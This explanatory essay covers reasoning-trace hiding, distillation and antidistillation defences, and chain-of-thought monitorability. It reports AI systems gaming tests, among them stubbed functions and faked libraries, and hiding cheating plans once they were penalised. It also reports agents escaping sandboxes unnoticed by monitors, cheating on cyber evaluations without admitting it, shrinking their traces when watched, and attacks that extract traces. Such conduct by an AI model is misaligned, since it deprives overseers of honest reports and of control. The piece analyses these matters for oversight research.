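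After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than the one trained on visible output, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Most of that lead disappeared after OpenAI gave both students further reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the exact-trace student then stayed ahead only at the highest level of answering-time computing power OpenAI tested, and did worse than the other student at lower levels. Asianet Newsable says only that the advantage persisted at higher budgets, which makes the result sound stronger than it was.

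The length of the traces may explain the reversal. In *Compress-Distill*, students trained on raw traces hit the 8,192-token limit on up to 15.4% of questions, while the 8B and 9B students trained on compressed traces hit it on at most 1%. A student that has learned to write at length does badly when it reaches the limit before finishing. If that happened at OpenAI, the exact traces taught its student to use a large token budget well, which is useful but less than a general improvement in skill.

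OpenAI has an interest in this result. It hides its models' raw traces, has intellectual property to protect, and cites the study as evidence that hiding traces can limit the spread of cyberattack skills to models without safeguards. But it also reported the lower-compute results, which weaken that case. The findings support the fairly modest claim that exact traces contain something useful that the visible output lacks, and that further training can make up for some of what is missing.

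### Can someone rebuild the missing trace?

Hiding the raw trace works only if nobody can extract it, and providers have got better at preventing that. OpenAI reports that automated attacks aimed at extracting reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But these defences don't prevent people from reconstructing a trace, which requires only the teacher's visible answer.

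Zhang and colleagues tested whether such traces are good training data. They mainly targeted GPT-5 mini, and the model that wrote the reconstructions had learned what traces look like from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the 7B Qwen student's accuracy in percent. JEEBench consists of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Training data | MATH-500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
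| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers | 58.0 | 21.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and reconstructed traces | 77.6 | 42.3 | 28.9 |
| R1's own answers and traces | 79.8 | 44.8 | 33.2 |

The paper's headline result, the rise from 56.8% to 77.6%, is a real difference between two training sets, but most of it comes from how badly the first set worked. Training on the reconstructed traces raised the student's original score by 6.4 points on MATH-500 and 14 on JEEBench, and did not improve it in programming. The last row also counts against seeing this as the theft of GPT-5 mini's reasoning, because R1's traces are free to download and gave better results on all three benchmarks.

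Some of what the student learned must have come from R1 through the reconstructions. Another version of the experiment gives a sense of GPT-5 mini's contribution, because it replaced R1 with a far weaker open model, a 1.5B model distilled from R1. The weaker model's own traces brought the Qwen student to 63.2% on MATH-500, and traces reconstructed from GPT-5 mini's output brought it to 73.2%. GPT-5 mini's visible output therefore added about ten points in that version, although the student finished only two points above its starting score.

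Zhang and colleagues also treated R1 as a closed model, which let them compare reconstructed traces with real ones. The results depended on the quality of the reconstructing model's training examples. In one test, that model learned from R1's traces on other questions and was given only R1's final answers on the new ones. A student trained on its reconstructions scored 77.6% on MATH-500 and 44.9% on JEEBench, compared with 79.8% and 44.8% for a student trained on the real traces. When the reconstructing model had learned from the weak open model instead, the scores fell to 66.4% and 29.7%.

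*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* reports that a 1.5B student trained on reconstructed traces often matched or beat one trained on the teachers' real traces. When the teacher was the closed model GPT-5.6-Luna, adding reconstructed traces to its answers raised the student's score by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH-500. However, these gains are over a student trained on answers alone, the same baseline that made the GPT-5 mini result look so large.

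The paper also measured how closely the reconstructions resembled real traces. For each problem, a judge model saw a teacher's real trace and two reconstructions, one based on that teacher's response and the other on a different model's response with the same final answer. The judge preferred the matching reconstruction 57% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A visible response therefore reveals a little about the reasoning behind it, such as the choice of method or notation, but far too little to recover the trace.

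### Traces in the student's own style

If reconstructed traces can match real ones, those that suit the student better might even outperform them. *TraceForge*, by Yan Wang, tests this by training copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 prompts from coding sessions with Claude Fable 5, varying only the source of the traces and answers. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short programming problems, and the scores are percentages.

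| Source of traces | Source of answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Rebuilt in Qwen's style | Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| Rebuilt in Qwen's style | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Rebuilt by Zhang and colleagues' method | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.7 | 6.6 |

The first two rows share the same questions and answers, so they give the fairest comparison. The student trained on the rebuilt traces scored 3.7 points higher on HumanEval+ (six problems out of 164) and 7.1 points higher on MBPP+ (27 out of 378). Each figure comes from one training run, and the runs were unstable. The student trained on Fable 5's traces scored 66.5% on HumanEval+ early in training, ten points ahead of the other student, then dropped to 33.5% before recovering. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at every checkpoint.

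It isn't clear what the "originals" were. *TraceForge* calls them Fable 5's real traces, but also says that no provider releases real traces. If the coding logs contained summaries, the experiment compared full-length synthetic reasoning with condensed reasoning, and it would be unsurprising that the full-length reasoning taught more.

Style is only one possible reason for the difference. The rebuilt traces may also be more complete or more direct than Fable 5's, as well as more familiar to a Qwen model. The third row is evidence against style as the main cause, because Qwen3.8-Max also writes in the family style, yet its student did far worse than both of Fable 5's. The paper also advertises a service that supplies such traces, so its comparison with a rival method in the last row needs to be repeated independently.

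### Does the student need the teacher's actual reasoning?

On this evidence, a student can usually learn about as much from plausible reasoning that reaches the right answer as from the teacher's actual reasoning. This agrees with the experiments in which damaged traces did students little harm as long as most steps followed from one another. But a correct answer doesn't guarantee that a trace is good training data. Lee and colleagues' rationalised traces also ended correctly, and they made a student much worse at mathematics.

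The teacher still matters because it supplies correct answers to hard questions. These experiments mostly used problems that open models can solve without help. R1 scores 91.6% on MATH-500 and GPT-5 mini scores 92.0%, so a model that learned from R1 could probably have worked out most of the steps itself. On a problem that only the closed teacher can solve, that model would have to produce steps it couldn't work out itself. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to be more valuable when the closed model is much stronger than any open one. It would be if it worked, but it would also be harder, and their experiments don't test that case.

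OpenAI's study doesn't settle the matter either, because it compared exact traces with the summaries customers see, not with traces rebuilt from those summaries. A provider that wants to know how much it gains by hiding its traces would need to compare exact and rebuilt traces on tasks that open models can't do.

### What antidistillation tries to do

Antidistillation is an attempt to keep the trace visible. The provider alters it so that it stays useful to readers but trains students poorly. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, state the aim as an optimisation problem:

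$$\min_{R}\ \mathrm{Perf}(S_R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(r_i, R(r_i)) > \tau \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here *R* is the rule for rewriting traces, *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th raw trace, and *S*_R is a student trained on the rewritten traces. Perf is the student's score on real tasks. Sim measures how similar a rewritten trace is to the raw one, and τ is the minimum similarity the provider will accept. The final answer is unchanged because customers need it.

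The score has to come from real tasks because a student can learn to predict altered text very well without getting better at mathematics. In *Compress-Distill*, for example, students trained on cut-off traces had low training loss but poor accuracy.

Ding and colleagues looked for features of a trace that matter more to a student than to a person. They began with the size of the training signal at each token. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability *p*_y, and gives each token *i* in the vocabulary a probability *p*ᵢ, the squared length of the gradient (the direction in which training pushes the student's scores for the next token) is

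$$1 - 2p_y + \sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, the squared errors in its probabilities sum to 0.02. If it gives that token a probability of 0.1, they sum to 1.62, which is 81 times as much. Tokens to which the student assigns low probability therefore dominate its training, and many of these turned out to be self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait". Removing self-talk removes much of the training signal but very little information.

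The other change puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. For the sum 36 + 59, a rewritten trace might begin "The last digit is 5, because 6 and 9 make 15." People are used to this order from mathematics, where a theorem often comes before its proof. But a student model that learns to write this way must state results before working them out. In effect, Ding and colleagues set out to create the fault that Lee and colleagues found in rationalised traces, which tended to mention the answer too early.

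They trained a 1.5B model to do the rewriting, which added about 4% to the compute needed to generate the traces. A 32B student trained on the rewritten traces scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 54.2% for one trained on the originals, a difference of about two problems out of 30. Li and colleagues measured 16.7% for an instruction-tuned version of the same model before training on any traces, so on a rough comparison the rewritten traces still produced about four fifths of the gain that the originals did.

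The reordering probably reduces the reasoning's value as training data more than the removal of self-talk does. A large gradient isn't necessarily useful, and the performance of Li and colleagues' student models fell far less when keywords were missing than when steps were in the wrong order.

Some methods use the student's weaknesses more directly. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, also modify traces after the teacher has written them, but Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting can badly damage the quality of the text. Another proposal concentrates on a trace's thought anchors, its most influential sentences, and makes its changes at words where the reasoning could branch. In a first demonstration, it made students worse while the text stayed coherent. This approach is attractive because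 a few edits might do most of the harm to the student, but a sentence that sets out the plan or admits a doubt is often the one a reader most needs to see unaltered.

### Changing how the teacher writes

A provider can also interfere while the teacher is writing, by making some words less likely. This requires a measure of how much a piece of text would help a student. Let *x* be a question and *y* the teacher's trace and answer. One such measure is

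$$v(x,y) = -\big\langle \nabla L,\ \nabla \log \pi_S(y \mid x) \big\rangle$$

where *L* is the student's loss on real tasks, π_S(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives to *y*, and the angle brackets multiply the two gradients together. The second gradient is the direction in which training on *y* would move the student. If moving that way would lower its loss on real tasks, *v* is positive.

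The provider then makes valuable text rarer. If the unaltered teacher writes *y* with probability π_T, the released version writes it with probability

$$\pi_{R}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_T(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

where λ sets the strength of the defence. Allouah and colleagues prove that this is the best a provider can do for a given *v*, if it may depart from the original teacher only by a fixed amount. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, approximates this rule token by token. The provider doesn't know whose model will train on its output, so it calculates *v* for a small stand-in student.

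Calculating gradients during generation is slow. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the logarithm of the teacher's probability for *y* minus the logarithm of the stand-in's. Text that the teacher finds natural and the stand-in finds surprising probably reflects something that the stand-in hasn't learned. With this measure the rule becomes

$$\pi_R(y \mid x) \propto \pi_T(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\ \pi_S(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

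which is a blend of the two models. Suppose the teacher gives one of two possible words a probability of 0.8 and the stand-in gives it 0.2. At λ = 0.65, the strength that the researchers used on GSM8K, the blend writes that word only about 40% of the time. In this case the weaker model has overruled the teacher.

### Why does an adaptive student recover most of the loss?

Most tests of antidistillation assume a passive student, one that trains on everything it gets and gives every example equal weight. Nobody who suspected that the data had been altered would do that. Allouah and colleagues describe the situation as a game, in which the provider chooses the released text to make the following quantity small, knowing that the student will then choose its weighting to make it large:

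$$\min_{\pi_R}\ \max_{\pi_E}\ \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

Here π_E is the mix of examples the student trains on after weighting, and 𝔼 is the average value of an example in that mix. The provider has to stay close to its original teacher, and the student has to stay close to the released text because it can't learn from examples it doesn't have.

The student's best reply is to weight each example by *e* to the power η*v*, where η sets how selective it is. This has the same form as the provider's rule with the opposite sign, so putting the two together gives

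$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_T(y \mid x)\, e^{(\eta-\lambda)\, v(x,y)}$$

If both sides measured value in the same way and η equalled λ, the defence would cancel out and the student would in effect learn from the unaltered teacher. In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because the student has a limited number of examples and the provider has estimated value for a different model. But the formula shows the approach's basic weakness: the defence only makes good examples rarer, so a student that can recognise them can give them more weight.

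The researchers tested this with the 7B model distilled from R1 as the teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the stand-in and Llama-3.2-3B as the final student. The adaptive student used only the traces that the passive student had. Accuracy is in percent.

| Benchmark and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
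| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, blend with the stand-in | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH, blend with the stand-in | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's GSM8K score by 23 points, but adaptation restored about 17 of them, leaving the student with a loss of about five points. The teacher also lost about five points, and generation took nearly three times as long, so a provider would make its own customers' answers worse by as much as it held back the competitor. On MATH, the teacher lost less than a point, but adaptation still restored about 70% of the student's loss.

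The examples in the paper suggest why weighting works so well. A valuable trace works through a problem about miles driven in nine years, step by step, and looks normal. A low-value one starts on a problem about a spaceship and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. A reader could easily spot and discard the second. Simple filtering helped, but it recovered much less than weighting did, so the defences must also do subtler damage.

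Weighting is a mild form of adaptation, and a better-equipped developer could also ask new questions or rewrite the traces. Allouah and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on what gets through. Javaheri and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning after distillation is another way round a defence. A developer that doesn't trust the visible trace can also ignore it and rebuild one from the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that making traces hard to imitate takes something away from users without preventing imitation.

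These results come from small models and school mathematics, so the numbers could differ for a frontier teacher. They still set a standard that proposed defences should meet, and Ding and colleagues' rewriting has not yet met it. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation more expensive or the copies worse.

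### What do readers lose?

By some measures, readers lose very little when traces are rewritten. Ding and colleagues showed 31 people pairs of traces and asked which was more informative. Most found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals, and clearly more informative than summaries. Rewriting might even help readers, since those in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment rated raw traces poorly.

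Blending with a stand-in also kept the traces fairly readable. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score traces from 1 to 5 on how well a reader could identify and check each step. The blended traces scored close to the undefended teacher's, and traces from antidistillation sampling scored lower. A human rater who scored 30 of the traces without knowing their source mostly agreed with Claude.

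But a trace can be informative without being what the model wrote. The raw trace for 36 + 59 included a slip to 85. A version with the self-talk removed and the conclusion first would start with the total, 95, and then explain it. That version would be better for teaching arithmetic, but it would hide the slip. This kind of rewriting removes the hesitation and changes of direction that an overseer looks for in a trace.

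Interfering during generation has a different drawback. The model has the visible trace in its context when it answers, so the answer may depend on it. But some of the words are there because they make poor training data or because a weaker model preferred them, so a reader can't tell whether a strange step is a flaw in the teacher's reasoning or a product of the defence.

Rewriting a model's reasoning before publication hides the trace that produced the answer. An outside researcher therefore can't test whether the answer depended on a step by deleting it from the published version, because the model didn't use that version to reach its answer.

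## Why do developers publish, summarise or hide reasoning?

The largest American developers show customers a summary and withhold the raw trace, rather than rewriting it to prevent imitation. Google and Anthropic both showed much more at first.

| Developer | 2024–25 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hid o1's raw traces from its launch in September 2024 and showed summaries | Summaries; raw traces encrypted |
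| Google | Showed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's traces in December 2024, switched to summaries in May 2025 | Summaries; raw traces encrypted |
| Anthropic | Showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces in February 2025, began summarising long ones in May 2025 | Summaries; raw traces encrypted |
| DeepSeek | Showed R1's raw traces and released its weights in January 2025 | Open weights; raw traces readable |
| Moonshot, Zhipu | Released open-weight reasoning models during 2025 | Open weights; raw traces readable |

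Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning traces, so a company that wants to hide them also has to keep the weights private.

When OpenAI announced o1, it gave three reasons for hiding the raw trace: user experience, competitive advantage, and being able to monitor traces that it had not trained to be presentable. A few months later, after R1 had made full traces free to read, OpenAI started showing more detailed summaries.

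Anthropic at first let users see its model's reasoning. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that a visible trace helps users trust answers and helps researchers spot bad behaviour. But it called the feature a research preview and warned that people might study the traces to get round Claude's safeguards. Three months later, it released Claude 4 with a smaller model that summarised long traces, and customers who needed the originals had to contact the sales team.

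Anthropic and OpenAI both now emphasise copying. Anthropic describes Claude's reasoning as the most valuable kind of data for a distiller, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. OpenAI similarly says that a trace can contain information the final answer leaves out.

### Who paid for the reasoning?

A company that has spent heavily on a reasoning model doesn't want to supply its competitors with training data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a developer loses more by helping a competitor than it earns from the competitor's fees. Anthropic seems to agree. It says it has given up significant revenue from trillions of tokens of traffic to keep distillers out.

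Protecting traces may be slowing competitors down. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's estimate that distillers now extract 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the estimate covers only tokens taken from Anthropic's own platform, so some distillers may have moved to other providers.

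Safeguards against distillation may have helped delay one Chinese model. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but fell behind. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model a quarter of the size, and says it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

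Critics reply that AI companies did the same to everyone else. *distilling the arguments down* compares the companies' complaint to one from authors and publishers, who object that AI companies used copyrighted work without permission to build competing products. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, says distillation is standard practice, though using closed models for it has long been a grey area. Olmo learned from both open and closed models, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Elon Musk's company xAI has distilled from OpenAI.

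Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended distillation in an essay in August 2026. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that he wants to protect the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe" and thinks the US can't lead in AI if it restricts this kind of learning. He also warns against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI. Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it would gain from a rule that lets it learn from their models.

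These replies make a good case that the companies apply a double standard, but they don't show that a company ought to publish its traces. Zuckerberg's principle covers only what people can observe, so it doesn't apply to hidden traces.

The two sides also often mean different practices when they argue about distillation. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, accepts distillation within a company or under a permissive open licence. It objects to "adversarial" distillation, in which malicious actors copy a model covertly, often in breach of its terms. CNAS uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for unauthorised extraction at scale that benefits a foreign adversary or companies under its control. That definition excludes xAI's distilling from OpenAI, although this harms OpenAI's investment just as much. CNAS is mainly worried about China,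 while the companies also have a commercial concern.

### Does a copy keep the safeguards?

One argument for hiding traces is about safety and applies regardless of who owns the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled model can acquire strong coding abilities but little or none of its teacher's safety training. OpenAI gives the example of a teacher that helps with ordinary coding and defensive security. A student trained on that harmless output may learn skills that also work for attacks, and the student's developer can release it without the teacher's protections.

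Anthropic accuses Zhipu of extracting cyber capabilities from American models to develop GLM-5.3. A US government testing centre judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build a complete exploit.

The best reply is that the student's developer decides whether the student has safeguards. A responsible developer can train a distilled model to refuse dangerous requests, while an irresponsible one can use reinforcement learning to give a model dangerous skills without a teacher model. Hiding traces therefore matters only for developers that would skip the safeguards and couldn't easily build the skills themselves. Some such developers may well exist, and delaying them has some value.

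Developers of other models can still learn from a model's reasoning when its trace is hidden. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to do this. A distiller can write a candidate trace and ask the model to criticise and improve it, or ask the model to grade an answer and explain its method in full. Both are hard to detect because ordinary customers make the same requests for legitimate reasons.

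CNAS recommends measures to control who gets access. It wants American companies to share warning signs with one another, and the government to clarify that doing so doesn't break antitrust or privacy law. If these measures worked well, companies would have less reason to hide reasoning traces from everyone else.

### Would readable traces expose private data?

A model working in a customer's files may copy a password into its reasoning trace. According to The Indian Express, Panfilov and colleagues warned that attackers could use a flaw they had found to retrieve passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to paid services). The attack worked even on encrypted traces from someone else's session. Providers have since patched the flaw.

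This is a strong reason to keep strangers from reading a trace, but a weak one to hide it from the customer whose data it contains. Encryption may even have made accidental leaks more likely. People who posted their session logs publicly couldn't read the encrypted blocks, so they couldn't spot and delete a password inside them.

The argument is stronger when the person asking the question isn't the provider's customer. A bank's chatbot may have confidential instructions from the bank in its context, and its trace could reveal them to anyone who opens a chat. Providers can keep that trace from the public while still showing it to the bank, which could reasonably read it. Anthropic, for example, now ties each trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the organisation whose request produced it.

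### Would an audience spoil the trace?

OpenAI's early wish to keep traces unpolished has some experimental support. In March 2025 the company reported using GPT-4o to read a stronger reasoning model's traces during training, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. The stronger model often wrote in its traces that it was about to cheat. In one case it found that the tests only checked whether a function finished, so it made the function return "true" without doing the work. In another it built an empty imitation of a data analysis library and replaced 19 project files until the tests passed.

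The researchers then penalised the model for writing such plans. It learned to leave them out of the trace and went on cheating. So if developers train a model to write traces that look good, they may lose the evidence that makes the traces useful to a monitor.

Companies don't want their products to write embarrassing things in front of customers. A company that shows the raw reasoning trace therefore has a reason to train the model to keep such things out of it. Showing a summary written by another model instead removes the need for that training.

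Publishing reasoning traces puts pressure on developers to polish them, but doesn't force them to. Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning even though it said it had not applied its usual character training to it. DeepSeek, however, rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. A company can resist the pressure, for instance by promising not to train on the content of traces and letting an outsider verify this. A company that hides its traces can keep that promise more easily, but others will find it harder to check.

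### What do customers lose?

When providers hide a model's reasoning, they still bill customers for its tokens as well as those in the answer. A summary may leave out the working that customers would need to check.

The raw trace often wouldn't help users much, because it is long and can be misleading. Someone who wants to verify a calculation is better off with a clean derivation, which the model can put in its answer. But a software developer whose agent has just deleted the wrong folder may learn more from the original trace, because a tidy explanation written afterwards may not show where the agent went wrong.

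Defences against copying also burden customers. KultureGeek reports that API accounts created since August 31 cannot change certain parts of the earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, and that some customers had to adapt their software. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests that its filters block. Anthropic says the filters wrongly block less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million.

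### What do researchers lose?

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Much of what is known about the incident comes from the agents' traces, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Logs of actions can show what an agent did but often don't make clear why, and investigators need to know why to judge whether the same thing will happen again.

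Research on training depends on traces too. The experiments with damaged traces, for example, relied on open models. Nemotron is one of the few model families with open post-training data, and much of that data came from Chinese open-weight models. So American researchers who want traces to study or train on already rely heavily on Chinese companies releasing theirs.

Anyone can use open models to study general questions about how imitation affects a student, and a defender of hiding could say that this is good enough. But studying open models can't replace an audit of a particular closed model, because a finding about R1's faithfulness doesn't show whether the reasoning of Claude or GPT-6 Astra reflects what drives its answers.

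### Hidden from the public, or lost to monitors?

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues, a group of 41 researchers from AI companies and research institutions, published a paper describing chain-of-thought monitoring as a fragile opportunity for AI safety. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability (Galetti, 2026, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*). A company can follow this advice and still hide every trace from the public, because it can encrypt traces so that customers can't read them but its own monitor can still read them in full.

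A monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one before the model writes its next token. Understanding AI explains that a model with 100 layers, looped twice, might reason nearly as well as one with 200 while needing less memory. Looping also makes the model do more computation between written tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

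The effect on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning looks large. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

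Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than its predecessors. OpenAI instructed its models to alter their reasoning in particular ways and counted how often they succeeded. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its trace. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only actions, with no reasoning text to publish or hide.

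A model's ability to control its reasoning trace doesn't prove that it means to deceive anyone. OpenAI later studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that, in some tests, those with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to greater ability, design changes, training methods and pressure to save computing power. Its earlier research had found that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, so a developer may have to spend more to keep its models monitorable.

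AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, as the institute had warned in May. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can do, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, but the result still suggests that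 an overseer who can no longer read a model's reasoning can't simply rely on watching its actions.

Hiding traces from the public and losing them for monitors are separate problems, but they affect each other. Some defences against copying change how the teacher model writes its reasoning, which would also hurt monitoring because there is no unaltered trace to read. And if customers and independent researchers can't read traces, they learn that the traces have become sparse or misleading only when the company or a government tester tells them.

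Copying could also give companies a reason to prefer models that write less, since nobody can copy reasoning a model never wrote down. This is only a possible motive. Understanding AI lists capability and cost as the attractions of recurrent depth, and doesn't mention protection from copying.

### Can a few outsiders read the raw trace?

The most promising compromise is vetted access, in which a company hides raw traces from the public but lets selected researchers read them under rules about what they may keep and publish. AISI already works this way. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, found that all of them cheated, and read their reasoning to see why. AISI often found no mention of the cheating in the traces, which it could not have learned without access to them.

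A few auditors with a few thousand traces pose little risk of copying compared with the millions of exchanges that companies accuse distillers of collecting. The arrangement is weak because the company usually decides which auditors get access, what they see and when their access ends.

OpenAI invited METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak, by then an OpenAI employee, coordinated with METR. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, employees who deal with outside auditors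 may now be more cautious, and auditors depend on those employees.

Access to reasoning traces would be more reliable if a company promised it in advance for every major model, to an auditor it couldn't choose alone. The auditor would need the raw traces, because a summary might omit what the auditor was looking for. The auditor would also need a way to check that the model had written them. This arrangement would serve safety audits well, but would do nothing for customers and little for open science.

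Companies could serve more researchers by publishing a small, fixed sample of raw traces with each model. OpenAI did something similar when it announced o1, publishing full traces for a handful of problems. A student model can learn something even from a small sample, but R1's traces are already freely available, so a few hundred more from a closed model would probably give away little. The drawback is that a company will be tempted to choose traces that make its model look good. Letting an outside group pick the problems would help.

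### What do contracts and laws forbid?

Contracts are the main legal protection against distillation. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged that the Chinese campaigns they detected breached their terms of service, because the aim was to train competing models. Open developers can instead permit training on their models' output, as DeepSeek did with R1.

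A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and a developer that buys transcripts from a reseller or finds them on a public website may never have accepted the provider's terms. Some intermediaries help customers who want to comply. For example, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, lets users restrict themselves to models whose developers allow distillation. CNAS notes that this is voluntary and won't stop anyone determined to ignore it.

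CNAS thinks that distillers who use fraudulent credentials to reach American services may also be committing wire fraud or violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Those laws concern how someone gets access, so a customer who pays under their own name and then trains a competing model on the output has probably broken only a contract.

Export controls don't fit well either. The US Commerce Department can restrict exports to foreign companies by putting them on its Entity List, but according to CNAS, the department doesn't currently treat answers from a model over the internet as a controlled item. Listing a company might therefore not stop an American provider from answering its queries. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not listed Chinese open-weight developers over distillation.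 A rule that took effect on November 19 could make training harder for Chinese companies by restricting their access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, but it doesn't regulate what they train on.

Congress has considered a bill targeting distillation, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. Congress, 2026). It was introduced in the House on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would have the State Department identify and publicly list foreign companies that distil American models, and it would authorise sanctions. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

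The bill's definitions are narrower than its title suggests. Legisletter's *H.R. 8283* explains that the bill protects only closed-source models, whose weights are private and which outsiders reach through the owner's app or API. It defines an attack as querying such a model to replicate it or train a competitor while evading the owner's access controls. That would cover the use of fraudulent accounts but not training on an open model's traces. Because the bill focuses on foreign actors, it also leaves out an American company that distils from another. A company could show its customers every trace and still be protected, because whether a model counts as closed depends on its weights and how people access it, not on what it displays.

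A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, leaves "distillation attack" undefined. Two members of the House introduced it on October 22, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with industry on a definition and on voluntary standards for preventing such attacks. The institute and industry would have to decide whether training on traces from a public log counts as an attack.
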